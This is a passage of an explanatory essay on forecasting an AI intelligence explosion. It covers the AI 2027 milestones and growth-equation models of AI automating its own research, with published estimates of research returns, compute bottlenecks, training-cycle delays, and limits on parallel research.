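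Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the amount of work isn't fixed. Their argument can be illustrated with an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, when carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. If each experiment teaches researchers ten times as much, they need far fewer experiments, and progress can be much more than twice as fast, even though Amdahl's law seems to allow at most a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect AI-generated data to replace much of the data that would otherwise come from people.

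This is a good answer when better choices can replace slow work, but it is weaker for steps that nobody can skip, such as a large training run. The objection also applies differently at different milestones. A superhuman coder leaves much of research to people, and the estimate of 5 already reflects that. A SAR by definition does the whole job better than the best researchers and 30 times as fast, so the only remaining limits are chips and waiting time.

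A critic who accepts that definition should therefore dispute how soon a SAR would arrive. Building better AI involves a lot besides coding and experiments, and four years of human work may be too little to teach AI all of it. If the teaching took 12 years of human work, the first gap in the table would last 14 months instead of 4.8 and would exceed the forecast's median for the whole takeoff.

### The most likely year and the medians

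Many readers took the scenario as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's figures for the superhuman coder show how much a most likely year and a median can differ.

| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | Most likely year | Median |
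|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 |
| Extending the horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 |
| Adding up the gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 |
| Adding up the gaps, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 |

When the scenario came out in April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. All three forecasters assumed no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median was about three years later than the scenario's date of March 2027.

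The takeoff forecast also assumes that the coder arrives in March 2027, and its estimate of how long takeoff would last depends on that early date. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles serious enough to delay a SAR would have delayed the coder too. Someone who expects the coder in 2033 therefore can't simply add 13 months to get a date for superintelligence.

### The scenario against events so far

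AI has fallen behind the scenario on task length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when it came out in August 2025. A reader replied that the accelerating line on the scenario's chart reached four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised tasks, which suggests about one hour at 80%. Another reader noted that the best model scored 75% on the coding test SWE-bench at the end of August, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI has since passed 85%.

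Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger criticism using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the task lengths in the scenario are 111 times what OpenAI reports and 114 times what Google reports. Extrapolations of METR's trend are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. On these figures, the scenario's horizons are about three times METR's, which at the current doubling time puts AI roughly six months behind the scenario.

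The forecast already accounts for the larger gap, between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland required a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, which he treated as equivalent to six months on real ones, a factor of 20. Replacing 20 with 33 or 41 adds at most about one doubling to the required horizon, or a few months to the forecast. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is more worrying for the forecast. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have in the scenario or on METR's trend. If that continues, dates for a superhuman coder based on extending METR's trend will be increasingly too early.

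AI seems to be speeding up research sooner than in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as it does in the scenario five months later. Even if AI does worse than expected on long tasks, it may be more useful to researchers than expected, because they can divide their work into shorter pieces and check the results themselves.

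## A model of AI improving its own software

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated AI's speed-up separately for each milestone, partly from guesses and small surveys. Other researchers start from a formula that economists use for technological progress and ask what happens when AI does all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. If progress keeps getting faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools an AI uses.

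Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy ideas have gone. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

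If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the general version of this model in 1995, to describe technology in the whole economy. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

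dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of software, measured by how much research work AI does per unit of computing power |
| dA/dt | How fast that level rises |
| L | The amount of research labour |
| δ | A constant for the productivity of each researcher |
| λ | How much extra researchers help. At 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate one another's work |
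| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find. At 0, a fixed workforce would improve software by the same percentage every year. Above 0, the percentage falls as software improves |

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on the chips and the software:

L = CA

where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Chan and colleagues use this relationship to reach their estimate of millions of AI researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If better software then halved the computing power needed for each token, the same chips could run 40 million.

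Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The number of chips is fixed, so δC^λ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as software gets better, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, software improves by the same percentage every year. If λ is smaller, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

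Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. We can estimate r from the work of human researchers. If their number, L, and the level of software, A, have both grown at constant rates, L^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so software's growth rate was λ/β times the workforce's. For example, if software doubled 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubled once, r is 1.4.

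Ord's paper instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the returns to research effort pass 1 at the same point, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

Ord notes that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous rather than more intelligent. Chan and colleagues argue that it can also cover more capable AI if we assume that gains in ability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. It may undervalue ability, since a crowd of mediocre researchers may never match one genius. The equation is therefore a much better guide to whether research would speed up than to how far AI would surpass human ability.

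### A worked example and its infinite ending

Suppose that λ − β is 0.5 and that software starts out growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which makes it about three times as good after a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the same rate for recent progress in language models. If A starts at 1, the equation is dA/dt = 1.1 A^1.5, and its solution is

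A = 1 / (1 − 0.55t)²

where t is the number of years since AI took over all the research. The growth rate is 1.1 / (1 − 0.55t).

| Years | Level of software | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 4 | 2 times |
| 1.36 | 16 | 4 times |
| 1.64 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1.80 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1.82 | Infinite | Infinite |

Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 1.6 years. Ten weeks later, at about 1.8 years, the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinitely good software.

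The formula has to stop matching reality before 1.8 years, because it contains no limit on what a chip can do and no minimum time for an experiment. In the final week of the example, software improves from 10,000 times its starting level to infinity, but training a single new model can take months. The infinite result is not a prediction, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that software will become infinitely good.

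A formula that eventually fails may still be a good guide to what happens before then. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas for growing it, which allowed the population to grow faster. A curve fitted to this history would also have reached infinity at some date. Growth slowed instead, but only after a very long period of acceleration.

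In the worked example, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is 100 times as good as at the start. At the starting rate, people would achieve the same improvement in about four years. Someone who doubts the tenfold speed-up therefore has to argue that something would hold AI back well before software gets that good, not just that software can't improve forever.

### Estimating the returns to research

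Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. They measured software progress by the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

The central estimates for the three fields ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include many values at which progress would slow down.

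The data are also poor. Counting the papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the work on computer vision that contributed much to residual connections, a design feature of modern language models. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume that software improved steadily. Chan and colleagues note that researchers had more and more chips over the same period. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to research may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

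Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85. With computing power weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software grew at about 1.1, which makes r just under 1. They also calculated that if experiment compute stopped growing, the effective value of r would fall to a third of each estimate, putting every estimate below 1.

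Estimates for other kinds of software vary just as widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated r at 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for general problem-solving programs. The evidence makes accelerating progress quite plausible but doesn't show that r is above 1.

### Ten times as fast within 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of software progress. The next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

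The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues add up nine, to be on the safe side:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it makes in a year at today's pace. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows progress.

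The estimated λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would much more than double the rate of progress, despite any duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

That hope helps with whether progress accelerates, which depends on the ratio, but not with how quickly, which depends on the difference. If λ were 0.70 and β were 0.505, r would be the same, but progress would take 32 months to become ten times as fast. So even someone who fully accepts the estimates of r should treat 17 months as a rough figure.

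In another respect, the calculation is cautious because it starts from today's pace, although full automation would presumably speed up research immediately. If λ is 1.40, the formula can't give a sensible size for that jump, because it implies that a workforce 900 times as large would make progress nearly 14,000 times as fast overnight.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate this initial jump separately. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each of a company's researchers with 30 copies that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour. This AI matches the company's average researcher, so it is less capable than a SAR and perhaps comparable to AI 2027's superhuman coder.

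Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of how much faster software would then improve. Five AI researchers' direct answers imply about 10 times as fast, and their answers to more detailed questions imply 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's own growth formula gives 15. They chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. Every doubling within this range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same chance as one between 16 and 32.

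Their estimate of r starts from the efficiency of computer vision and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for the efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
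| Researchers use up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. Their r is not simply λ/β, because the adjustments already account for a fixed number of chips.

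In Davidson and Houlden's median case, progress also accelerates very gradually. Each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% for Chan and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 23%, so a growing workforce makes less difference.

### A ceiling on software

Davidson and Houlden also set a limit on how good software can get. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times what a brain performs in its first 30 years. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

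AI could probably go further, because human learning is far from perfect. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, by Davidson and Houlden's count, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Developers would train an artificial network of that size on much more data. People also spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their jobs, often from poor teaching materials. Multiplying Davidson and Houlden's guesses for these and other possible gains gives 4 to 14 further factors of ten. They lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap.

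The ceiling is therefore 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The ceiling is one of the weakest inputs. The largest past gain they mention is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress then begins to slow. With the ceiling 11 factors of ten above the starting level, the middle of the paper's range, software would be about 70 times as good as at the start when the slowdown begins.

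### Several years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different inputs. They measure results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and they attribute half of that progress to better software and half to more computing power. Because the simulation adds no chips, software has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year.

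The table compares their results with a simpler calculation of the chance that the initial jump would be large enough if the pace never changed afterwards and there were no ceiling.

| Overall progress | Simulation | Initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
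| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the one-year probabilities, presumably because the runs that speed up roughly balance those that slow down. It has a clearer effect on the four-month probabilities, because some runs accelerate into a short burst of very fast progress. The 57% figure therefore depends mainly on how much faster research would go when it is first fully automated, and much less on r. If research became only two or three times faster at that point, the probability would be a good deal lower.

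The first version of ChatGPT came out roughly three years after GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. A similar improvement within a year, starting from AI that can do all of a company's research, would take AI well past human level in many fields. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new kind of AI.

They tested some of their assumptions and found that allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32% in this version, although it also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling. From a rough comparison, they estimate about a 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

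A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a short period near human level. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.9 and software initially doubles every three days. Progress slows from the start, yet AI still makes about five years' worth of progress in the first year, about a year and a half's worth in the second, and one year's worth in the third. So r matters most for how long fast progress lasts, while the speed in the first few months depends more on the initial jump.

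### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or by using robots to build more of them. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares these two feedback loops with the software one. Davidson and colleagues estimate r for each loop and the chance that the loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating if people did not decide to hold it back.

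| Loop | Main delay | r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About three months to train a leading model, and much less to improve an existing one | About 1 | 50% |
| Better chip technology | Many months to bring a design into factories and make enough chips | About 4 | 65% |
| More chip production | Years to build new factories | Above 1 | 80% |

They expect the software loop to speed up most suddenly, partly because it has the shortest delays. A company can immediately use a better AI to help develop the next one, but it can't use a better chip design until a factory has made the chips. AI companies can also automate software research more quickly than chip production. Software research is done entirely on computers, its tasks are less varied, and the company already employs people who know how to do them. Building chips involves a lot of physical work,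 and developers would have to collect new data on it slowly in the real world.

The initial jump should also be largest for software. In early 2025 a leading company had only a few hundred people doing software research, by Forethought's estimate, and AI running on existing chips could add the equivalent of millions more. In interviews cited by Forethought, experts thought a specialised AI that thinks 100 times as fast as human chip designers might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the following year. Chip production would probably gain least at first, because new factories take years to build. Companies can get more chips for AI sooner by diverting them from other uses, but only until AI is using all of them.

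The software loop is nevertheless the least certain to keep accelerating. The estimated r for chip technology is so high because chips have improved a lot for each doubling of research effort, although some experts think today's kind of chip is nearing its physical limits. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve the technology, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for shortages.

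The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values and put the chance of accelerating progress at 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three. A burst of software progress could also produce AI that quickly automates chip design and finds ways to shorten manufacturing delays. But if software progress slows before AI gets far beyond human level, the next acceleration may not come until there are new chips or factories, and AI could stay near human level for years.

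## What could lengthen the period near human level

Several limits on the feedback loop could keep AI near human level for longer, and the growth equation for AI software leaves them out or understates them. They include the supply of chips for experiments, the time each round of improvement takes, tasks that AI can't do, and how many researchers can usefully work at once.

### Experiment compute

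Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Here it gives research effort, F, from experiment compute, K, and research labour, L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much compute matters, and ρ, as in Davidson's takeoff model, sets how easily labour can replace it. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into a simpler one, called Cobb–Douglas:

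F = K^γ L^(1−γ)

In a Cobb–Douglas production function, enough labour can always make up for a fixed stock of chips. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with equal weights on labour and compute and a ρ of −0.2. The table extends this example, holding compute at 1. The last column covers the case where every experiment needs labour and compute in a fixed proportion.

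| Research labour | Effort, Cobb–Douglas | Effort, ρ = −0.2 | Effort, fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 24 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 1 |

A ceiling doesn't have to make takeoff slow. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with 900 times as much labour, which would multiply research effort by 30 under Cobb–Douglas and by about 10 with a ρ of −0.2. A tenfold increase is still a big jump, although there is no jump in the last column. The ceiling limits research effort much more later, as the AI workforce keeps growing.

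Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without more chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour replaces compute easily, and the usual condition applies, that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), r × (1 − γ) must be above 1, where γ is the weight on compute. With a γ of two-thirds, r must be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill found that a fixed stock of experiment compute cuts the effective r to a third. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of people would eventually cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

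The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. If compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the ratio of pay to the price of compute, σ is above 1. The estimate is 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

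They then repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of its raw experiment compute. If the largest training run grows tenfold, each of these experiments also needs ten times as much compute, so a company with ten times the experiment compute can run only as many as before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In the theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero corresponds to the last column of the table.

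The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. The first estimate is also insecure, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold.

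How much the need for large experiments would slow AI progress depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Developers already use small training runs to predict how well larger ones will perform, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If human researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, and AI researchers from runs a ten-thousandth of full size, then AI researchers could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But that would be a one-off gain. If near-frontier experiments are the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs for progress to keep accelerating.

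Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little. A company that tested a similar idea on small models might wrongly reject it. This is one way the growing supply of chips may have inflated past estimates of r.

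AI researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the two uses as separate inputs, alongside human labour and the compute for training. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes they use all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers. A company that ran that many would have to give up revenue, and to add more it would have to take chips from experiments or training.

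### Time per generation

Even with plenty of chips, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the length of one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. The table compares cycles that always take three months with cycles that each take half as long as the one before.

| Cycle | Finish with fixed cycles, months | Finish with halving cycles, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
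| 3 | 9 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.99 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 6 |

If every cycle takes the same amount of time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so AI can't become infinitely capable by then, however large the improvements are. When each cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months, and capability becomes infinite even if every cycle adds the same small amount.

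Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the durations of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an unlimited total. The first condition requires the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the nth cycle took 3/n months, ten cycles would take about 9 months, a hundred about 16 and a thousand about 22. The total would grow ever more slowly but without limit, so capability would never become infinite.

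Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without capability ever becoming infinite. Suppose AI's capability on some scale starts at 10 and is squared every three months. It reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after a year 10 million billion. The percentage growth rises with each squaring, but capability is always finite. The growth equation gives infinity in similar cases because it has each improvement speed up research immediately, without waiting for a cycle to finish.

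This makes rising growth rates hard to interpret. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economists' models would imply a date at which it becomes infinite. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, no such date would exist. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because whether one happens depends on the whole future course of growth.

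Ord's result does less to rule out a short takeoff than it might seem, because superintelligence requires only a finite improvement. The number of generations between human-level AI and superintelligence matters more. Four generations would take a year if every cycle lasted three months, but nearly six months if the first cycle lasted three months and each later one took half as long as the one before. Sixteen generations would take four years in the first case and six months in the second.

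Ord expects cycles to shorten until they reach some minimum. Growth would accelerate until then, continue at a steady rate that could be very fast, and eventually level off as AI approached other limits. If each cycle improves software by 20%, then in one year four cycles would make it about twice as good, and weekly cycles would make it about 13,000 times as good.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar conclusion with an equation in which better AI joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents software from becoming infinitely good. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' average figures, the number of tenfold improvements made so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 10 times as good as at the start would be 100 times as good after one doubling, 10,000 times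 after two and 100 million times after three. Near the start, people could hardly tell this growth from an explosion.

The most obvious source of delay is the training run, which can take three months or more. One way to avoid this delay is to keep improving an existing model through further training or better tools. Some of these improvement cycles take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its instructions and the software through which it works. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

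Companies can also shorten training by making it more efficient. If a company needs a quarter as much compute to train an equally good model, it can finish in about three weeks instead of three months. But the more of that saving it uses to finish sooner, the less it has left for training a better model. Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for training time hardly changed their results, while Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these workarounds can go. Training time therefore seems more likely to add months than years to a takeoff, unless AI needs many full retrainings to get well past human level.

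### Tasks that resist automation

People have to do any part of the research that AI can't, which could slow progress. AI Futures Project forecasters have already responded to a version of this objection based on Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on research in any field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. So if AI is already superb at coding, getting even better at it may speed up research very little.

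The share of work left to people doesn't have to stay fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The strength of the second effect matters a great deal. In Davidson's bottleneck formula, for example, output can grow at most a hundredfold when people still do 10% of the work, but four hundredfold if their share falls to 5%. Learning new tasks keeps raising this limit, which AI will reach if it only becomes cheaper to run.

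In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model AI that improves both software and hardware. As Chan and colleagues describe the result, automation that advances quickly enough in both areas could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. This is a good reason to doubt that a single hard-to-automate task must stop the feedback loop. It doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they will slow the others.

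Tadepalli doubts that superb AI researchers would soon produce AI that is superb at everything, and Ord adds a reason for this doubt. Even unlimited effective compute might not make AI excel where there is no clear way to score its work. AI could then stay near human level in those areas for years after it had far surpassed people in mathematics and programming.

### Limits on parallel research

If AI could do every research task, a company could run millions of AI researchers, but it would still have to find useful work for all of them at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy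 is worth almost nothing.

The growth equation partly allows for this through λ, but it sets no upper limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell finds the lack of a limit implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

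Trammell therefore adds a limit that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount these tools can handle. If a company has 10 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 9.9 million add nothing. Further growth in useful effort then depends on how quickly the tools improve.

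| How quickly parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research effort available | The usual models still apply |
| More slowly than that, but faster than technology overall | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to support steady growth | Progress may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all be done in parallel. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that the more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more repetition and wasted work there will be.

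Copies of the same AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI replaces human researchers. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with the physicist Niels Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to give their AI researchers more varied ways of thinking than any human team has.

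Trammell doesn't conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion, because hardly anyone has measured them. The argument mainly weakens the inference from past estimates of r. This model still gives no software explosion if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, we also need to know how quickly people and AI can improve coordination. Trammell proposes an experiment that companies could run now. They would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, and see when extra agents stop helping.

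### Predicting the date and detecting the onset

Even if someone knew r exactly, chance would still affect the date. Li and colleagues study this with a model in which new ideas arrive at random, and more often on average as software improves. They use Chan and colleagues' figures, including a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and leave out the delay discussed above. In their model, progress still reaches infinity if r is above 1 and not otherwise, so chance affects only the date of an explosion.

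The date when the formula reaches infinity is a rough estimate of when progress would become extremely fast. Its uncertainty depends on whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few big ones.

| Improvement from each idea | Average time to infinity, months | 90% range, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
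| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

A little luck makes a big difference to the length of the wait if each new idea brings a tenfold improvement, because most of the wait is for the first few ideas. If each idea brings only a small improvement, early and late arrivals largely cancel out.

Waiting doesn't make the forecast more precise in relative terms. If ideas double the quality of software, the 90% range for the time remaining always runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. When that doubling time is one month, the range is about two to seven months. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes twelve months would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their example begins at 4.5 months, so a government that waited until AI had taken over all the research would start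 too late.

Uncertainty about r adds a long tail that the median alone doesn't show. Li and colleagues tried a spread of values based on one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. Counting the cases where r is too low, the chance of no explosion within five years is about 37%. The average wait is infinite even when r is above 1, because values just above 1 give extremely long waits.

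An older forecast is a warning about such extrapolations. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Detecting acceleration is a separate problem. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every idea arrive and knows both the starting rate and exactly how quickly that rate would rise in an explosion. The observer has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to decide, which leaves an average of about ten months before the formula reaches infinity. If each idea doubles the quality of software, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take about 17 months to arrive and leave less than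 two months.

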